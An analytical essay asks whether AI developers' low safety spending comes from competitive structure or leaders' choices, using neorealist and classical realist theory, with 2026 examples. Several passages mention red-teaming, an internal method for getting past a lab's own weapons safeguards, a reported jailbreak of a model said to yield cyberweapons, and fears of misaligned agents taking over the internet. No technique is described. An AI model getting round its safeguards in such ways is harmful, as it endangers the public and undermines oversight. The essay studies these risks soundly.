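# Why AI developers underinvest in safety: competitive structure or leaders' choices, as neorealism and classical realism would explain it

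## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write, program, analyse and increasingly act on computers without step-by-step direction. Few companies build them. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a guide to the research group Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the world's AI chips, lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers and investors. They also pay people to keep the models from doing harm, but devote a small part of their resources to that work.

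Underinvestment in safety needs explaining because the people in charge don't think their products are harmless. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Yet Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6%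 of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

Underinvestment in safety is usually blamed on competition between developers. Amodei himself writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that a business that follows rigorous safety procedures is slower, and so risks losing out to businesses that don't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) blames competition without qualification. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expects market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms privately understand that great harm is probable.

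The claim that "the race did it" can mean two different things. It can mean that competition leaves a lab no alternative, so that anyone in Amodei's position would set much the same safety budget, or that competition makes neglect possible and tempting, and leaders then choose it. The media scholar Dave Karpf holds something like the second view. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls the present race for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but also insists that nothing about the AI future is inevitable. Most people who blame the race do not specify which they mean. If competition leaves no alternative, persuading or replacing chief executives would not help, and only new rules or a different set of competitors would. Scholars of international relations have argued over the same distinction for decades in explaining war, and their terms are useful here.

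### Safety work, and a share of what

Safety work is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes one team that does part of this work by training the company's models to be honest and harmless, testing whether they stay that way in a broad range of circumstances, and building safeguards around them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes other common practices. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. They also "red-team" their models, or deliberately attack them to find weak points, and sometimes release a model to a few users before the rest.

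A developer's safety share is the fraction of its compute (the computing power of its chips), staff or money that goes to safety work. These fractions can differ a lot. For example, a lab might assign a tenth of its researchers but only a fiftieth of its chips to safety.

Even for compute alone, the safety share depends heavily on the denominator. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a made-up example of the disclosure they would like companies to publish. The imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research (the category that includes safety research), 4% for safeguard classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use), and 19% for serving customers. Much of the remainder sits idle. One could correctly report this company's safety share as 4% of all compute, as 8% with the classifiers included, or as about 6% of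 research compute. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research and development compute, so the same work would make up a smaller share of the company's total compute.

The numerator, safety work, is also hard to measure, because some work serves both safety and sales. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and more marketable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, sought a definition that would hold up against companies willing to relabel their work. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and chose to err towards counting work as capabilities. A company that draws the line for itself has an incentive to err the other way, so self-reported safety shares are probably too high.

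A bigger safety share also doesn't necessarily slow the race. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from customers, they get worse service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so the lab is not pacing. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later.

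### Too small compared with what?

Underinvestment means a safety share below some stated benchmark, and people who argue about it often use different benchmarks. A share as small as 6% might be enough if safety researchers had no good use for more chips.

The most demanding benchmark is usually the social optimum, the share that would be best counting everyone who stands to gain or lose. Nobody can observe it, and estimating it requires a model of how safety spending reduces danger and a guess at how likely catastrophe is. Those guesses vary enormously. The social optimum is also different from whatever the labs would agree on among themselves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares racing labs with labs under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. He notes that this differs from a social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and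 losses outside the labs' own stakes. So every lab could be satisfied with an agreement to end the race, and the labs could still underinvest from the public's point of view.

A developer can also fall short of the standard it calls adequate. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), for instance, measures the company against its charter, and the first heading is that the technical problems of AI safety "are solved". Using a company's own standard avoids the argument over whose values to use, but the company can pick a vague standard or lower it later.

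Promises are public commitments with a number or a date attached. They are the easiest for outsiders to check, but they may also be the least demanding, because nobody has to promise anything difficult.

A lab might promise to spend 5% of its compute on safety and spend 6%, when its chief executive has written that 15% would be adequate and the social optimum, which we can't observe, is 25%. The lab would have kept its promise but spent less than its own chief executive considers adequate and less than is best for society. Another lab might promise 20% and spend 12% when the social optimum is 10%. It would have broken its promise without underinvesting in the social sense.

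Something like the former case happened at Anthropic in 2026, though it involved a result rather than a percentage. In February the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had written that fully addressing the risks "requires even more prudence" than the company's approach until then, and in particular a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes more generally that one can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

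The benchmark also affects where one looks for a cause. If a developer broke a promise, somebody decided to break it, and one can often find out who and when. But spending may fall short of the social optimum without anyone in particular having decided that it should.

### Structure, anarchy and the two realisms

Structure means the features of a competitive situation that no single participant sets alone: how many rivals there are, how strong each is, and whether any authority above them enforces rules. The head of a lab can decide to double its safety team, but not how many competitors it has. The distinction is slightly blurred in frontier AI because the market is an oligopoly, meaning it has so few sellers that each one's choices alter the conditions the others face. For example, OpenAI chooses its own speed, and that speed is part of the structure Anthropic faces. Economists handle this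 with the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. All the labs might prefer a slower race and still be in an equilibrium where they go as fast as they can, because a lab that slowed down alone would be worse off.

Anarchy, in international relations, means the absence of an authority above states, not disorder. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and go for long stretches without fighting, but if one attacks another, there is no police force to call. Companies have governments above them, so the term fits them only in part. It fits better on the question of how fast to build AI. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Gan points out in his paper on the race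 that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

Neorealism, or structural realism, is a theory Kenneth Waltz founded in 1979. It explains the main patterns of world politics by anarchy and the distribution of power. It assumes that states have the same needs, above all survival, but differ in strength. No state can be sure what the others intend or count on rescue, so each looks after itself. States that do this badly suffer, and the others copy those that do it well. According to the theory, this is why rivalry keeps coming back under kings, elected presidents and revolutionary committees, and why studying rulers' personalities explains rather little about the broad pattern.

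Classical realism is the older tradition. Its twentieth-century figures include Hans Morgenthau and E. H. Carr, and its adherents often trace it back to Thucydides. It holds that power constrains states while purposes, history and judgement decide what they do, a position that Jonathan Kirshner defends today. States are moved by fear, honour and appetite for power as well as the desire to survive, and two states in the same position may act differently. Classical realists therefore leave room for contingency, the dependence of an outcome on decisions or events that could have gone otherwise in the same structure. They tend to think badly of human nature and, if anything, judge leaders more harshly than neorealists do, because a leader who had a choice can be at fault for making it.

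### Replace the leader, keep the rivals

Whether structure "causes" an outcome depends on how tightly it constrains the people within it. For example, a woman driving home in a single lane of solid traffic moves at walking pace, and so would her cautious father or her reckless brother. The traffic is a determining structure, meaning that the outcome would be much the same whoever was in charge.

At three in the afternoon the same road is busy but flowing. Speed cameras catch anyone who drives much above the limit, which means a fine, and other drivers honk and flash their headlights at anyone who goes too slowly. The father drives at 70 kilometres an hour and the brother at 95. Here the road is a constraining structure, because it rules out or penalizes some outcomes but leaves a range within which the driver decides.

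An enabling structure makes an outcome possible or tempting without settling whether it happens. A straight, empty road at two in the morning, with the cameras off, is an example. The brother drives at 160, while the father drives at 70, as he did in the afternoon. It would be odd for the brother to tell a judge that the road made him do it, but the road did contribute, since he could not have reached 160 at half past five even if he had wanted to.

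We can sort these cases with a counterfactual, asking whether the outcome would change if a different leader faced the same rivals. For an AI company, the question is whether the safety share would be much different if someone else ran the lab and faced the same competitors with the same chips and investors. If it would not, structure determines the share. Otherwise, structure at most constrains or enables it, and the leader's choice belongs in the explanation.

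The replacement leader in this test has to be someone who could plausibly have got the job, because a leader willing to shut the company down would not show what options ordinary executives have. The test also has to allow enough time to see whether a change lasts. A new chief executive might triple the safety budget in the first month, then lose the job by the end of the year after investors revolt, with the budget back at its old level. A neorealist would reasonably count that as evidence for the structural explanation.

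The question also has to specify which outcome it is about. A cautious leader might greatly raise one lab's safety share while hardly affecting the danger to the world, because the other labs carry on. In Gan's model of the race, when one lab adopts the slower pace that would suit all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. So structure could largely determine the outcome for the industry even if managers decide each company's budget.

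### A cause that needs no race

If the leader changes and the safety share stays low, competition is one possible cause. Another possible cause would remain even if the developer had no rivals.

A company with no competitors can still underinvest in safety, because it would not pay for most of the damage from an accident. Suppose an accident with its model would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $48 billion, and a $100 million safety measure would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm to society as a whole, but only $20 million of that would be the company's own loss, so a company that cares about profit would turn it down.

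Let s be spending on safety and p(s) the probability of an accident, which falls as s rises, though by less with each further dollar. Let L be the company's own loss in an accident and E the loss to outsiders. A profit-seeking company keeps spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar, where −p′(s) × L = 1. Society would want it to continue until −p′(s) × (L + E) = 1, which requires more spending whenever E is above zero. Neither condition depends on the number of rivals. Economists call E an externality, and the standard remedy is to make the company pay for it, for instance through liability. This works poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

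Some of the harm a lab imposes on others depends on the number of rivals. In Gan's model of the race, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them, so each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. A lab with no rivals would bear that whole loss itself, but it still would not bear all the harm to the public, so low safety spending by a monopolist is unsurprising.

Competition can also increase investment in safety, depending on who is competing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to other firms, which build products on it. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to charge them more. In the paper's model, competition among the buying firms generally raises that investment. Because this result concerns rivalry among a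 developer's customers, we can infer little from it about rivalry among developers, but it is enough to rule out the claim that more competition always means less safety.

Replacing the leader is only half of the test, and the other half is to keep the leader and remove the rivals. If safety spending then rises, competition was holding it down. If it doesn't change, the likelier explanation, at least for a leader who follows profit, is that most of the harm would fall on other people. A leader who also weighs harm to outsiders, whether or not the firm would be legally liable for it, could spend more. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take any social losses into account. How much a firm does so may depend on the law or on who runs it.

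## What neorealists and classical realists claim about structure

Kenneth Waltz set out to build a kind of theory that earlier realists had thought impossible. Hans Morgenthau, the best known of them, was fond of Pascal's remark that world history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, and liked to ask how anybody could make a system out of that. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz thought that Morgenthau's respect for accident had "dampened his theoretical ambition". Waltz's solution was to leave such accidents to historians and explain only the patterns that recur whoever is in power, such as alliances against whichever state is growing too strong.

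### Waltz's argument, premise by premise

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) argues roughly as follows:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them or settle their disputes.
2. States want at least to survive, whatever else they want.
3. States all do much the same jobs, and differ mainly in how much power they have.
4. States that compete badly lose ground, and others copy the ones that compete well.
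5. So states in similar positions come to behave alike, and the same patterns return under very different governments.

Waltz calls the condition of states under anarchy "self-help". A firm in a well-governed country can rely on a single supplier because a court will enforce the contract. A state that relies on another for its food or defence has no such court to turn to if the other breaks the agreement. It therefore tends to keep the means to feed and defend itself, even when sharing the work would be cheaper.

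Waltz calls states "like units" because they all do the same jobs, even states as different as China and Luxembourg. Each taxes its people, makes laws and arranges its own defence, whereas the ministries of a single government divide such work among themselves. States differ greatly in their capacity to do these jobs, and that is the only difference between them that Waltz includes in his theory. He leaves out ideology, form of government and the character of leaders, though he didn't think them unimportant. In his reply to critics in Robert Keohane's 1986 collection *Neorealism and Its Critics*, he explained that these factors need a theory of their own, much as economists have one theory for markets and another for firms.

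The reasoning that connects these premises comes from economics. In a wheat market with thousands of farmers, each grows as much as is profitable, and the combined harvest pushes the price down. No farmer wanted a lower price, and none can change it alone, even though they produced it together. Waltz thinks states create the international system in the same way. Each arms for its own safety, and together they create a world in which it is dangerous to be unarmed.

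A market also changes the firms in it, partly by selection. Firms with high costs lose money and shrink or close, so the firms that remain are mostly efficient, even if their owners never understood why they did well. Waltz valued this mechanism because he doubted that political leaders make carefully calculated decisions, and selection makes their reasoning matter less. Keohane objected that selection has little effect when states so rarely die. Waltz replied that states' fortunes still rise and fall, and that an inept state suffers for its ineptitude even if it survives.

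Waltz's other mechanism is socialisation, the pressure that members of a group put on one another to conform. His examples are Prussia and Bolshevik Russia. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the other continental powers copied its general staff. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 expecting world revolution to do away with diplomacy, but by 1922 they were bargaining with capitalist governments at Genoa and had signed a treaty with Germany. Russia's new rulers took up the habits of the old ones without being forced to, because a government that refused to deal with its neighbours would have had to face them alone.

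If neorealism is right, the wartime alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should have fallen apart after Germany's defeat, no matter who governed them. It did, though Waltz notes that Franklin Roosevelt had expected it to last. Waltz also finds balancing in ancient China and India and among the Greek and Italian city-states. These broad patterns do little to explain why a particular state acted as it did in a particular year.

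### How much Waltz thought structure settles

Waltz's first book, *Man, the State and War* (1959), makes a modest claim for structure. It sorts explanations of war into those that start from human nature, those that start from the internal workings of states, and those that start from anarchy. Waltz argues that anarchy is a permissive cause, meaning that wars occur because nothing prevents them. He borrows an example from Rousseau, in which five hungry men agree to trap a stag that would feed them all. A hare comes within reach, one man grabs it, and the stag escapes. The lack of an authority to enforce the agreement made this possible, but the man also had to prefer the hare. Waltz thought that explaining why a particular war broke out also requires looking at particular people and states.

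The 1979 book gives structure a larger role than that of a permissive cause, because selection and socialisation push states in a particular direction. Some critics took Waltz to mean that the system dominates the states within it. He denied this in his 1986 reply, writing that structures "shape and shove" but "do not determine behaviors and outcomes". Causes inside states also affect what happens, and a leader can sometimes resist structural pressure.

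His example of such a leader is Otto von Bismarck, who allied Germany with Austria-Hungary in 1879. Based on structure alone, one would have expected a rival alliance to form in response. France and Russia formed one only in 1894, four years after Bismarck lost office and his less skilled successors let a treaty with Russia lapse. This comes quite close to the test of replacing the leader while keeping the rivals. A neorealist can answer that the pressure to form a rival alliance was strong if only a virtuoso could hold it off, and only for fifteen years.

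Waltz writes that a state can behave as it pleases, but it will fare badly if some of its rivals are making reasonably intelligent decisions. Leaders may give way to structural pressure, or they may defy it and lose their position to others who don't. Either way, the outcome for the whole system can be nearly fixed even though each leader had a real choice.

By Waltz's own account, structure came close to determining what China did in 1950 but was only enabling for Japan in the 1980s. To decide whether structure alone supports a prediction, he asks how we would expect any state in the same position to act. A great power's forces were approaching China's border during the Korean War, and he thinks a Chinese government able to intervene would almost surely have done so. But he thinks Japan could have made itself a great power and lacked the inclination.

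Waltz was firm that he had not tried to explain the foreign policies of individual states. When the political scientist Colin Elman asked whether neorealism could also do that, Waltz answered in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, "My old horse cannot run the course and will lose if it tries." But as a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out, he was less cautious when he wrote of an "all-but-inevitable movement from unipolarity to multipolarity", meaning from a world with one great power to a world with several. The two statements are compatible if the first is about single decisions and the second is about the system as a whole, though it's easy to see why people disagree about what he meant.

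Waltz doesn't go as far as the fully determinist thesis that competition leaves leaders no alternative. John Mearsheimer comes closer. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he assumes that states live under anarchy, can hurt one another, can never be sure of one another's intentions, want to survive and act rationally. He concludes that a state is safest as the strongest power in its region, so great powers keep trying to increase their relative power even when all would be content with peace. Waltz expects states to seek enough power to be secure, while Mearsheimer thinks they can rarely know how much is enough.

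Mearsheimer applies a version of the replacement test when he writes that, for his theory, it does not matter whether Bismarck, Kaiser Wilhelm or Adolf Hitler led Germany in 1905, because what matters is how much power Germany had. Waltz cites Bismarck as proof that a leader can make a difference, but in Mearsheimer's theory he is interchangeable with the other two. Yet Mearsheimer too accepts that domestic politics or foolish leaders sometimes override the pressure of the system, and he expects the state to suffer when they do.

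### Kirshner's case for choice

Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics. Précis to a Symposium*, also starts from anarchy and agrees that states have to watch the balance of power. He disagrees with Waltz about how much follows from this. Power may determine who wins a dispute, but what states want determines which disputes they have and how bitter those become. Most great powers face no threat to their survival most of the time, so they can pursue other goals, including status and respect, and they don't all pursue the same ones.

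Even a state that cares only about safety usually has more than one way to be safe. Kirshner writes of a menu of policies, each of which would plausibly work. Suppose a country with a rising neighbour could protect itself equally well by enlarging its army or by finding an ally. Its need for safety explains why it does one or the other, but not why it picks one over the other. The choice may matter a great deal to the neighbour, which will respond differently to a bigger army than to an alliance.

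Leaders also choose without knowing what their choices will lead to. Kirshner distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Anyone can calculate that the chance of throwing a five with two dice is 4 in 36, or about 11%, but nobody can calculate the chance that a war will spread. Experts with identical information reach different conclusions because they hold different, often unspoken, theories of how politics works. Kirshner therefore rejects the bargaining models of war that assume rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds.

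Kirshner (2024), in *Classical Realism is not 'Everything, Everywhere, All at Once'*, adds that bad theories of politics survive because there are too few cases to learn from and each is too complicated. If he is right, Waltz's mechanisms are weaker than they seem. The other powers could copy the Prussian staff because they had just seen Prussia win two wars. A successful foreign policy is much harder to copy when historians can't agree on why it succeeded.

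Kirshner's most damaging argument against Waltz uses Waltz's own analogy between international politics and a market. A wheat farmer takes the price as given because his harvest is too small to affect it. But Waltz insists that a theory of international politics must be based on the great powers, which are always few. They are more like large oil producers, any of which can lower the price by pumping more. Kirshner draws here on the French classical realist Raymond Aron, whom he quotes by way of Robert Gilpin. Aron held that the leading states of every era had shaped the system more than it had shaped them.

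For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, each tonne costs $10 to make, and the price per tonne in dollars is 100 minus the total number of tonnes they sell.

- If each does the best it can given the other's output, each sells 30 tonnes at $40 and makes $900.
- If they agree to hold back, each sells 22.5 tonnes at $55 and makes about $1,013.
- If one of them then cheats and sells 33.75 tonnes, the price falls to $43.75. The cheat makes about $1,139 and the other about $759.
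- If they fight an all-out price war, the price can drop to $10 and neither makes anything.

The number of firms, their costs and their customers are the same throughout, but the results differ because of how much each firm trusts the other and how it expects the other to retaliate. AI companies are also oligopolists, though they may differ from states in other ways.

Kirshner infers that we can't predict from structure alone even whether great powers will balance against each other. He cites economists, including George Stigler, to show that oligopolists have more to gain by colluding than by competing. That is true in the example, but each firm is also tempted to cheat, and Stigler's paper is largely about how hard it is to catch a firm that secretly undercuts the rest. So an oligopolist has discretion, but some choices are much harder to sustain than others.

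Waltz had already conceded part of Kirshner's point. He wrote in 1986 that selection works less well among oligopolists, so one needs to know more about the individual firms and can predict less surely from market theory alone. He also held that a structure sets a range of outcomes. Kirshner goes too far when he concludes that we learn nothing from systemic theory alone, or nothing that classical realists didn't already know. The range of possible prices in the example is wide, from $10 to $55, but two firms that want to make money will not settle on $90. Much of the disagreement between Waltz and Kirshner is over how wide the range usually is, and one can only find that out case by case.

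### Why Britain appeased Hitler

Kirshner's own case is British policy towards Nazi Germany. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, repeatedly gave way to Hitler, most famously at Munich in September 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. The following March, Hitler violated the agreement and dismembered the rest of the country. Chamberlain's policy is hard to explain with neorealism, since one would expect a state that cares about survival to resist so dangerous a power sooner.

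Buck-passing, one explanation based only on calculations of power, holds that Britain spent little on defence so that France would have to spend more. Some evidence supports this. Britain had committed sixty divisions to the western front in the First World War, but for the next war it pledged two and hinted at two or three more. Kirshner grants that the British hoped France would bear the brunt of any land war, but he finds that the government held spending down mainly because it worried about financial stability. He also notes that France rearmed slowly too, though it shared a border with Germany and could not pass the buck to anyone.

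Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy offer the other explanation, that Chamberlain had no illusions about Hitler and wanted to delay the war until Britain was ready. Kirshner answers that the extra year did not improve the balance of power, partly because crippling Czechoslovakia freed twenty-five German divisions for use elsewhere. But Chamberlain could have wanted a delay that turned out badly for Britain. His private letters are better evidence of his aims. If he was trying to delay the war, they should show that he expected to fight Germany. Yet in late April 1939, a month after Hitler had broken the Munich agreement, he wrote, "Our chief trouble is with Russia," and he was still courting Mussolini.

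Kirshner's own explanation relies on history and ideology, which Waltz's theory leaves out. The slaughter of 1914–18 had left the British public desperate to avoid another war, so the government could win their support for appeasement. The policy persisted after it had plainly failed, Kirshner argues, because most of the people who ran British foreign policy loathed communism and were fairly comfortable with the idea of a fascist Germany dominating the continent.

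This is a good case against explaining appeasement by power alone, but it is weaker evidence that a different leader would have acted differently. The whole country dreaded war, and Kirshner attributes the ideology to most of the governing elite. If Chamberlain had resigned in early 1938, his successor would probably have come from the same circle, and the policy might hardly have changed. The replacement test would then have shown no difference, although the cause was neither anarchy nor the distribution of power. A leader can find it as hard to change the beliefs of a whole political class as to change the number of rivals. So when a change of leader makes no difference, the cause may be competition or shared belief.

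A better test came in May 1940, when Chamberlain fell and Winston Churchill was chosen to replace him over the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax. Later that month, with the army trapped in France, Halifax urged the war cabinet to explore peace terms through Italy, and Churchill refused. Both men faced the same Germany with the same forces. Krasner (2024), in *Do We Learn Anything from Kirshner?*, asks whether Churchill would have lost office and Britain would have sued for peace if the skies over Dunkirk had stayed clear and the army had not escaped.

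### Explaining everything after the fact

Stephen Krasner agrees with most of what Kirshner says but finds it unhelpful. Several of his examples suggest, though he doesn't put it quite this way, that a classical realist can explain any outcome if leadership, history and national purpose can all matter. For example, Kirshner attributes the fall of France in 1940 to a lack of national cohesion, while Krasner asks whether Germany simply had a better military strategy and went around the French fortifications. Classical realism doesn't specify in advance how much cohesion a country needs to avoid defeat.

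Krasner makes a similar point about hubris, the overconfidence that classical realists see behind many disasters. Kirshner's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but Krasner argues that its folly is clear only in retrospect. Iraq was fairly rich and had a relatively large middle class, and well-established research on democracy suggested that the plan could work. Many people also misread Hitler, because until March 1939 his demands were consistent with the principles of the Versailles settlement. Some outcomes, however, can be predicted from the distribution of power. Mexico and Canada are not going to attack the United States on their own, whoever governs them.

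Kirshner concedes that he has no theory of when national cohesion matters, but he makes no such concession about Iraq. Shortly after Baghdad fell, when American support for the war reached 80%, he wrote that the war would probably undermine the political aims behind it and that a tired and impatient America would eventually distance itself from the chaos.

A forecast made in advance is the right kind of answer to Krasner, but one forecast is weak evidence. This one doesn't separate the two theories, because the neorealists Waltz and Mearsheimer had both signed a newspaper advertisement against the war in September 2002. Kirshner also says that he could have been wrong about the outcome, "but not about the invitation" to catastrophe. That is reasonable to say about a reckless gamble, but it means that a successful war would not have changed his mind, which is the kind of problem that worries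 Krasner.

Kirshner uses a comparison to medicine to answer the charge that saying "everything matters" amounts to saying nothing. Any vital organ can cause trouble, but a doctor knows what to look for in a particular patient and which instruments to use. This defence is fair as long as the examination can contradict the doctor's first diagnosis. In the appeasement case, Chamberlain's letters could have shown that he was preparing for war, which would have seriously undermined Kirshner's account. Evidence can therefore prove a classical realist wrong about a case, but he still has no rule for telling beforehand which factor will be decisive.

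Kirshner also allows more prediction than E-International Relations' *Review* of his book suggests. The *Review* describes a future that human agency makes "utterly unpredictable", but in his own articles he thinks one can anticipate the range of choices leaders might make, and the plausible consequences of each, without knowing which they will choose. Waltz made almost the same claim about structure.

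Richard Ned Lebow, himself a classical realist, argues in *What is Classical Realism?* (2024) that Kirshner never properly defines the tradition and leaves out its ethics, above all the need for leaders to accept responsibility for their choices. Kirshner replies that his book lists ten tenets and spends ten pages placing the tradition among its rivals. More relevant here, Lebow also argues that outside constraints generally force weak states to be cautious, while powerful states have no such restraint and past success tempts their leaders to overrate their control of events. Leaders' choices should therefore matter most in the strongest states, a prediction that makes classical realism harder to fit to every outcome.

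Lebow's example is Athens, which sent an expedition to Sicily in defiance of the balance of power and nearly ruined itself. He takes it from Thucydides, whom both schools claim. Keohane quotes Thucydides' remark that the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta "made war inevitable", which is a very strong statement of the neorealist view. Lebow replies that Thucydides shows people responding to similar situations in very different ways, even within Sparta. But he admits that classical realists are better at diagnosis than prognosis.

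### Neoclassical realism

Many scholars hold a position between the two, which Gideon Rose named neoclassical realism in a 1998 review article, *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*. On his account, a state's relative power is the main influence on its foreign policy and, over the long run, limits its ambitions. But domestic factors affect how the state responds to international pressure. Leaders may misjudge how strong their rivals are, and some governments are much better than others at getting money and soldiers from their own society.

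In *From Wealth to Power*, one of the books Rose reviewed, Fareed Zakaria asks why the United States expanded so little abroad in the decades after its Civil War, although it was fast becoming one of the richest countries in the world. He finds that presidents and secretaries of state often wanted to expand, but the federal government was small and Congress blocked them. Expansion came in the 1890s, after the executive had grown stronger. Structure explains the direction of American policy, but the government's weakness delayed expansion by decades.

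Critics have objected to this compromise on behalf of both theories it combines. Jackson, in *Analyticism*, says the long effort to add perceptions and domestic politics to Waltz's theory undoes Waltz's work, because Waltz deliberately kept his account of structure spare and never meant it to predict what particular states would do. Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), complain that the theory now includes so much that little about it is distinctively realist.

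Krasner's worry about classical realism also applies here, since a researcher can blame any failed prediction on the filter. The best protection is to measure the filter separately from the result. Zakaria could do this because records show the American government's size and revenue whether or not it annexed anything. If the neoclassical realists are right, differences between states under the same pressure should have identifiable causes of this kind, and should shrink as the pressure grows or time passes.

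Neoclassical realists and Kirshner both consider domestic politics, but they would explain appeasement differently. A neoclassical realist would say that Germany's growing power put pressure on Britain to rearm and find allies, but financial worries and anti-communism slowed its response. In Kirshner's account, anti-communism also helped determine which country Chamberlain regarded as the main threat.

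## Applying the two accounts to AI companies

Waltz took his idea of structure from the economics of firms, but he changed it to fit states, which, unlike firms, have no government above them. Whether his argument works for AI companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how closely the leading labs resemble great powers.

### Labs as great powers

The leading AI labs are few, like great powers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner counts three American labs with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several Chinese companies also build advanced models.

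AI companies are competing for very large prizes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that in March 2025 investors valued Elon Musk's xAI at $80 billion, about 800 times its annualised revenue a few months earlier. That valuation makes sense only if investors expected xAI to win a large share of an enormous market. The paper also cites Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis describing the arrival of general AI as a turning point in history. It argues that whether they are right hardly matters for competition, as long as they believe it. This is a slight problem for neorealism, because the size of the prize then depends partly on the beliefs of individual leaders.

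The labs also lack a way to bind one another to an agreement. States have the same problem, since no court will enforce their treaties. Labs could sign a contract, but courts generally refuse to enforce agreements among competitors to restrict output, and a pact to delay new models might count as one. Having a government above them may even make this kind of cooperation harder for companies than for states.

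In other ways the labs behave quite unlike states. For one thing, they don't practise self-help. A great power would not rely on a potential rival for its army's fuel, but Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon, which is a major investor in it and also builds its own AI models.

Companies can also merge or fail without anyone dying. If a lab closes, its customers switch to another and its researchers find new jobs, which is easy in California because the state doesn't enforce noncompete clauses. This weakens the common excuse that a lab must do whatever it takes to survive. A head of state can justify doing so by saying that he owes his citizens their survival, whereas the head of a lab owes shareholders a return. If the head of a lab is right about the dangers of AI, winning carelessly would put more lives at risk than losing.

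Companies fail far more often than states, so selection should affect them more strongly. Keohane's objection to Waltz, that states rarely die, therefore has less force against a theory of start-ups. A founder may be free to choose caution, but the company may fail as a result.

### The authority above the labs

In June 2026 the American government took a lab's two best models off the market in one evening. Earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers who took part would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences.

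Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and tech industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Lobbying reportedly cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

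Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

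The government was worried about a jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reportedly found in Fable 5. Sacks said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Under the terms reported in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

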